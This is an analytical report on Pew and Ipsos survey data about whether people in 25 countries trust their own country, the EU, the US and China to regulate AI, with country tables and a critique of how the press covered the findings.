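India had the highest trust in the survey and some of the lowest awareness of AI. When Pew asked Indians how much they had heard about it, 35% said nothing at all and another 19% gave no answer, which makes 54%. Yet 89% trusted India to regulate it. The two groups must overlap, because together they come to more than 100%:

54 + 89 − 100 = 43.

At least 43% of Indian adults, give or take a point for rounding, therefore trusted India to regulate AI but had either heard nothing about it or given no answer when asked how much they had heard. Counting only those who said they had heard nothing, the minimum is 24% (35 + 89 − 100).

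The calculation assumes that Pew asked everyone both questions. If it asked only people who had heard of AI about trust, the percentages refer to different groups and can't be added. The topline lists no such restriction, but that doesn't prove there wasn't one.

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of answers like these in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He studied repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1956 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many of them had no opinion and picked an answer more or less at random because an interviewer had asked. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

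The Indian answers don't look random. People choosing blindly would have spread their answers across the options, but 71% said they had a lot of trust and only 4% expressed any distrust. Indians were also quite willing to give no opinion on other questions. 26% gave no answer about their feelings toward AI, and 31% were unsure or refused to answer about the EU as a regulator. Only 6% did so when asked about India, so many people who had no opinion about AI evidently had one about their own country as a regulator.

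That opinion may be sincere. Most people who trust a medicines regulator know little about pharmacology, and one reason to have a regulator is that the public doesn't need to understand it. Someone who thinks India generally handles new technology well can reasonably expect it to handle AI well too, especially after hearing Pew's short description of AI. But that person has not judged India's AI policy, and the 89% doesn't show how Indians would react to a particular law. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their country to an interviewer, since Pew surveyed India face to face.

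No other country has nearly as large a minimum overlap. The same calculation gives a minimum of 20% in Indonesia, 7% in Kenya, 4% in South Africa and zero in the remaining countries.

### Why another survey put American trust at 31%

Press reports often give a figure for Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI that is much lower than Pew's 44%. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the US came last among the countries surveyed, at 31%, and cited Stanford's AI Index. That figure comes from Ipsos (2025), and the index gives Pew's result on the next page. The index describes Pew's result as trust in "the government's ability" to regulate AI, although Pew asked about trust in the United States.

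Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 Americans between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Pew asked its question from 24 to 30 March, so events between the surveys can't explain the 13-point gap. Chance can't explain it either, since the gap's margin of error is about four points.

The difference in samples probably matters less. Pew used its randomly recruited panel, while Ipsos used its own online platform and included only people aged 18 to 74. Roughly a tenth of American adults are over 74. Even if these older adults were twice as likely as everyone else to trust the government, including them would raise the Ipsos figure only to about 34%. People who join online panels may also differ from others of the same age, and that effect is harder to estimate.

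The wording is a more likely explanation. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". Pew asked about trust in the country and offered "some trust" as an answer. In Pew's survey, 44% of American adults trusted the US, but most of them chose "some trust", and only 8% of American adults had a lot of trust. An American with some trust in the country could easily have disagreed with the Ipsos statement.

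Mentioning the government seems to make a large difference in Pew's own panel. In March 2025, 47% distrusted "the United States" to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about "the U.S. government", 62% had little or no confidence in 2024 and 67% in 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew asked about confidence instead of trust in those two surveys, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the difference of 15 to 20 points is larger than the 11-point gap in distrust between Pew's 2025 survey and the Ipsos one, where 58% disagreed with the statement.

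The US figure of 31% in the Ipsos survey is better supported than the country's last place, because Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were so close that the order of the three could be due to chance. In Pew's survey, the US ranked 20th of 25, and trust was clearly lower in Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece.

The two surveys' results also differ for many other countries. The correlation between them across the 21 countries they share is only 0.32. Trust was higher in Pew's survey in 14 of these countries, including Canada (64% against 40%) and Germany (70% against 49%). It was far lower in Argentina (33% against 61%). Even in India, trust was 89% in Pew's survey but only 65% in the Ipsos one, which covered mainly better-off people in towns and cities. Small changes in wording and sampling can evidently change a country's ranking a lot.

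## Trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI

People in the 25 countries generally trusted the EU more than the US to regulate AI, and the US more than China. A median of 53% trusted the EU, while 34% did not. For the US, a median of 37% did and 48% did not, and for China, 27% did and 60% did not.

In 18 countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than distrusted it. The same was true of the US in nine countries and of China in five. The table gives the figures from Pew Research Center's topline. The nine EU members come first, then the other 16 countries, and each group is in order of trust in the EU.

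| Country | EU: trust (%) | EU: distrust (%) | US: trust (%) | US: distrust (%) | China: trust (%) | China: distrust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 71 | 21 | 33 | 56 | 23 | 65 |
| Netherlands | 68 | 23 | 35 | 56 | 25 | 65 |
| Spain | 61 | 29 | 34 | 56 | 31 | 55 |
| Hungary | 56 | 34 | 56 | 32 | 43 | 46 |
| Sweden | 54 | 27 | 25 | 58 | 15 | 65 |
| France | 47 | 46 | 21 | 71 | 17 | 74 |
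| Poland | 44 | 45 | 37 | 52 | 13 | 75 |
| Italy | 42 | 42 | 32 | 52 | 33 | 50 |
| Greece | 38 | 58 | 37 | 58 | 34 | 60 |
| Nigeria | 72 | 13 | 79 | 11 | 79 | 11 |
| Australia | 59 | 35 | 30 | 67 | 15 | 82 |
| Indonesia | 58 | 27 | 54 | 33 | 64 | 24 |
| Kenya | 58 | 19 | 62 | 18 | 61 | 19 |
| Canada | 57 | 24 | 33 | 56 | 17 | 70 |
| United Kingdom | 56 | 28 | 37 | 48 | 24 | 62 |
| Israel | 54 | 35 | 70 | 22 | 22 | 67 |
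| South Korea | 53 | 24 | 58 | 26 | 21 | 62 |
| India | 44 | 25 | 64 | 17 | 27 | 51 |
| US | 43 | 40 | 44 | 47 | 13 | 76 |
| Japan | 43 | 21 | 41 | 32 | 7 | 73 |
| South Africa | 42 | 36 | 50 | 35 | 57 | 29 |
| Turkey | 36 | 49 | 23 | 66 | 32 | 52 |
| Mexico | 35 | 41 | 24 | 60 | 38 | 44 |
| Argentina | 31 | 35 | 35 | 41 | 39 | 37 |
| Brazil | 26 | 48 | 35 | 45 | 32 | 46 |
| **Median** | **53** | **34** | **37** | **48** | **27** | **60** |

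### The European Union

Among EU members, trust in the EU ranged from 71% in Germany to 38% in Greece. Outside the EU it ranged from 72% in Nigeria to 26% in Brazil.

Poushter and colleagues report median trust of 54% in the nine EU members and 48% in the 16 other countries, but none of those 16 has a figure close to 48%. Their median is halfway between the eighth and ninth countries, South Korea at 53% and India at 44%. Removing any one of the eight more trusting countries would lower it to 44%, and removing any of the eight less trusting ones would raise it to 53%. The six-point difference between members and non-members depends heavily on which countries Pew surveyed.

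In a few countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted their own country to do so. The gap was largest in Nigeria (72% against 46%) and Greece (38% against 22%), and smaller in Spain (61% against 55%) and Italy (42% against 37%). Because the same people rated both, the margin of error for each gap depends on how many rated them differently, which the topline doesn't show. Whatever that number is, the gaps in Nigeria and Greece are too large to be due to chance. Those in Spain and Italy are borderline, and a four-point gap in Kenya could easily be due to chance.

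In Germany, the Netherlands, Hungary, France and Sweden, the share of people who trusted the EU to regulate AI was within one percentage point of the share who trusted their own country to do so. Many people there may not distinguish between the two, which would be reasonable because national authorities help enforce the AI Act, an EU law.

In some countries, people on the political left trusted the EU to regulate AI more than people on the right did. One of the widest gaps was in the Netherlands (85% against 61%). Supporters of some right-wing populist parties in Europe also trusted the EU less than others did. In Germany, 43% of Alternative for Germany (AfD) supporters trusted it, compared with 78% of everyone else.

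Pew counted anyone with a favourable opinion of a party as a supporter, whether or not they voted for it. In its European surveys, Pew has usually classified a party as populist if at least two of three academic sources do: the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, the Global Party Survey and the PopuList. All three draw on the judgments of political scientists.

AfD supporters lower the German figure by only about seven points. The two groups' percentages average out to the national 71% only if about a fifth of Germans support the party. If its supporters trusted the EU as much as other Germans do, the national figure would be 78%.

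### The United States

Trust in the US to regulate AI ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 21% in France. In all 24 countries surveyed outside the US, people with a favourable view of the US were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view.

In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the US to regulate AI more than people on the left did, the reverse of the pattern for the EU. In Australia, 53% of those on the right trusted the US, compared with 15% of those on the left. In Spain, the figures were 45% and 21%. In nine of the ten European countries surveyed, all except Sweden, supporters of at least one right-wing populist party trusted the US more than nonsupporters did. These parties included the AfD in Germany, National Rally in France, Reform UK and Vox in Spain.

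One explanation is that people on the right abroad may have felt closer to the US government under Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency before almost all the interviews took place. Another is that people on the right prefer lighter regulation and consider it more effective. In February 2025, during the survey, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Both explanations would produce much the same gaps, so the survey can't distinguish between them.

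The survey's timing may also have lowered the overall level of trust in the US. Other Pew results from that spring show that opinion of the US had worsened in many countries since 2024. But the topline has no earlier figures on trust to regulate AI, so it is unclear how much of the 48% median for distrust predates Trump's return.

### China

Trust in China to regulate AI varied more across countries than trust in the European Union or the United States, from 79% in Nigeria to 7% in Japan. Kenya, Indonesia and South Africa were the only other countries where most people trusted China to do so.

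In 19 countries, people under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group did, compared with 21% of the older group. In several countries, part of the gap comes from older people being more unsure rather than more distrustful. Trust in the US differed by age in only ten countries, including Nigeria, where 82% of the younger group and 65% of the older group trusted it.

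China was ahead of the US in five countries:

- Mexico (38% against 24%)
- Indonesia (64% against 54%)
- Turkey (32% against 23%)
- South Africa (57% against 50%)
- Argentina (39% against 35%)

Argentina's four-point gap may be due to chance. Trust in the US and China was equal in Nigeria and differed by no more than a point in Kenya and Italy. In the other 17 countries, more people trusted the US than China, though the gap was only three or four points in France, Greece, Spain and Brazil.

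The five countries where more people trusted China than the US are all middle-income but have little else in common. Most Indonesians and at least half of South Africans trusted both, while most Mexicans and Turks distrusted the US and were somewhat less negative about China.

### Approval of EU law, or goodwill toward the EU?

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reuses Pew's three medians, and some press coverage of the index treats them as a judgment on policy. For example, dev.ua's Ukrainian news article *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* says the medians show greater global trust in the EU's approaches to regulating technology.

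The EU's lead is weaker outside its member states. The EU was more trusted than both the US and China in 13 countries, eight of them EU members. In the 15 surveyed countries outside the EU and the US, it was more trusted than the US in seven and less trusted in eight. Median trust in these 15 countries was 53% for the EU and 41% for the US, but the averages were closer, at 48% and 46%. The EU had a clearer advantage on distrust, which averaged 31% for the EU and 38% for the US.

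Where people trust the EU more than the US or China, they may do so because they approve of its approach to AI law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, while the US had no comparable federal law, so people who want binding rules would have good reason to prefer the EU. The differences by education fit this explanation. In 19 countries, more educated adults were more likely to trust the EU, and they are also more likely to have heard about AI. In the United Kingdom, 67% of people with a postsecondary education trusted the EU, compared with 49% of those with less education.

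But no question mentioned the AI Act or any other rule, and people had seen very little of the Act in practice. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, after interviewing had begun, and its rules for general-purpose models followed in August. British graduates also voted heavily to stay in the EU in 2016, so the education gap in Britain could just as well reflect their general opinion of the EU. Having AI rules is evidently not enough to win trust, because China introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI before the EU passed its Act.

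Among the 16 non-member countries, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was practically uncorrelated with the share who trusted the EU (a correlation of 0.06). If trust came from knowledge of EU law, it might be higher where people had heard more about AI. This is a rough test, since hearing about AI is not the same as hearing about the laws on it.

Another possible explanation for trust in the EU is that people who like it in general assume it will regulate AI well. In nearly every country, people with a favourable view of the EU were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61% of them trusted it, compared with 17% of people with an unfavourable view. That 44-point gap is much larger than the education gap in the United Kingdom, but Poushter and colleagues chose both examples, and other countries may differ.

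Trust in China to regulate AI also seems to depend heavily on people's general opinion of the country. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) gives the share of people with a favourable opinion of China in spring 2026. Across the 22 countries outside Latin America that appear in both surveys, this share correlates at 0.87 with trust in China to regulate AI a year earlier. In Nigeria, 78% had a favourable opinion of China and 79% trusted it to regulate AI. In Japan, the shares were 11% and 7%. Some of the correlation comes from Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, where most people trusted all three powers, but it is still 0.70 without them.

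Goodwill toward the EU is therefore the better-supported explanation, but it is incomplete. About four in ten Poles who like the EU did not say they trusted it to regulate AI. People who were mainly excited about AI also tended to trust the EU more than those who were mainly concerned. In Greece, the figures were 62% and 30%. Goodwill toward the EU may also rest partly on its record of regulating technology companies, so the two explanations may overlap.

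### Did China overtake the US and the EU in 2026?

Pew's 2026 survey, which covered 37 countries, has a chapter on the same subject by Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert, "Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?" The day after the chapter was published, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). The article attributes this finding to "Pew's latest survey", but its summary limits the finding to "12 countries and regions".

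Those 12 are probably the places Pew added in 2026, which also number 12: seven countries in Asia, three in Latin America, Ghana, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. The Pakistani newspaper article *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) provides some support for this. It names five places where people trusted China more than the US or the EU, and all five are among the additions: Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. If Pew had asked the question everywhere, Indonesia and South Africa would probably have been named too, since people there already trusted China more than the US or the EU in 2025.

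If this inference is right, no country has trust figures for both years, so analysts can't tell whether trust in any of the three powers rose or fell in a given country.

The News International reports that across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trust China to regulate AI, 35% trust the US and 34% trust the EU. Ten of the 12 places are middle-income, so the newspaper either used a subset of them or miscounted.

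CGTN's claim therefore seems correct for the places where Pew asked the question, but the headline makes it sound much broader. The 12 places don't include the US, Japan or any EU member. If the newspaper's list of five is complete, China was ahead of both the EU and the US in fewer than half of the 12.

Comparing China's 43% with its 27% median in 2025 would also be misleading, because the earlier figure includes many rich countries where China is unpopular. The nine middle-income countries in the 2025 survey make a fairer comparison:

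| Median trust to regulate AI | US (%) | EU (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine middle-income countries, 2025 | 50 | 42 | 39 |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 35 | 34 | 43 |

Trust in China is similar in the two groups of countries, and the largest difference is in trust in the US. But the comparison is between different countries, and Bangladesh and Pakistan may always have trusted the US less than Kenya and Nigeria did.

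Answers to Pew's broader questions suggest that opinion has changed. Moira Fagan, one of the researchers on both AI surveys, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, and linked this to the results on AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* reported that more people also had confidence in Xi Jinping than in Trump. *New poll shows eroding global trust in Trump and America* (Razdan, 2026), an earlier article on the same round of polling, put confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs at 23% across 36 countries. General opinion of a country and trust in it to regulate AI were closely linked in 2025, so trust in China to regulate AI may well have risen in some of the original 25 countries too, though Pew would have to repeat the question there to find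 out.

### Being ahead in AI and being trusted with it

A rising opinion of China is also different from a belief that it is winning the technological race. The London consultancy Public First polled 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. In 11 of those countries, people saw China as ahead in AI, but China did not rank first for trust (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*; The Next Web). Many people strongly trusted China, and many strongly distrusted it. Outside the US, 19% of people said they did not trust an American model.

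Public First asked about trust in AI models, while Pew asked about trust in the EU, the US and China to regulate AI. Someone could happily use a Chinese chatbot and still doubt that China's government would regulate AI well, or avoid the chatbot because of what the government might do with their data.

Americans can think highly of China's AI technology without trusting China to regulate it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more Americans thought China was ahead of the US in developing AI than thought the US was ahead, and this was true of both Republicans and Democrats. A year earlier, only 13% of Americans had trusted China to regulate AI effectively.
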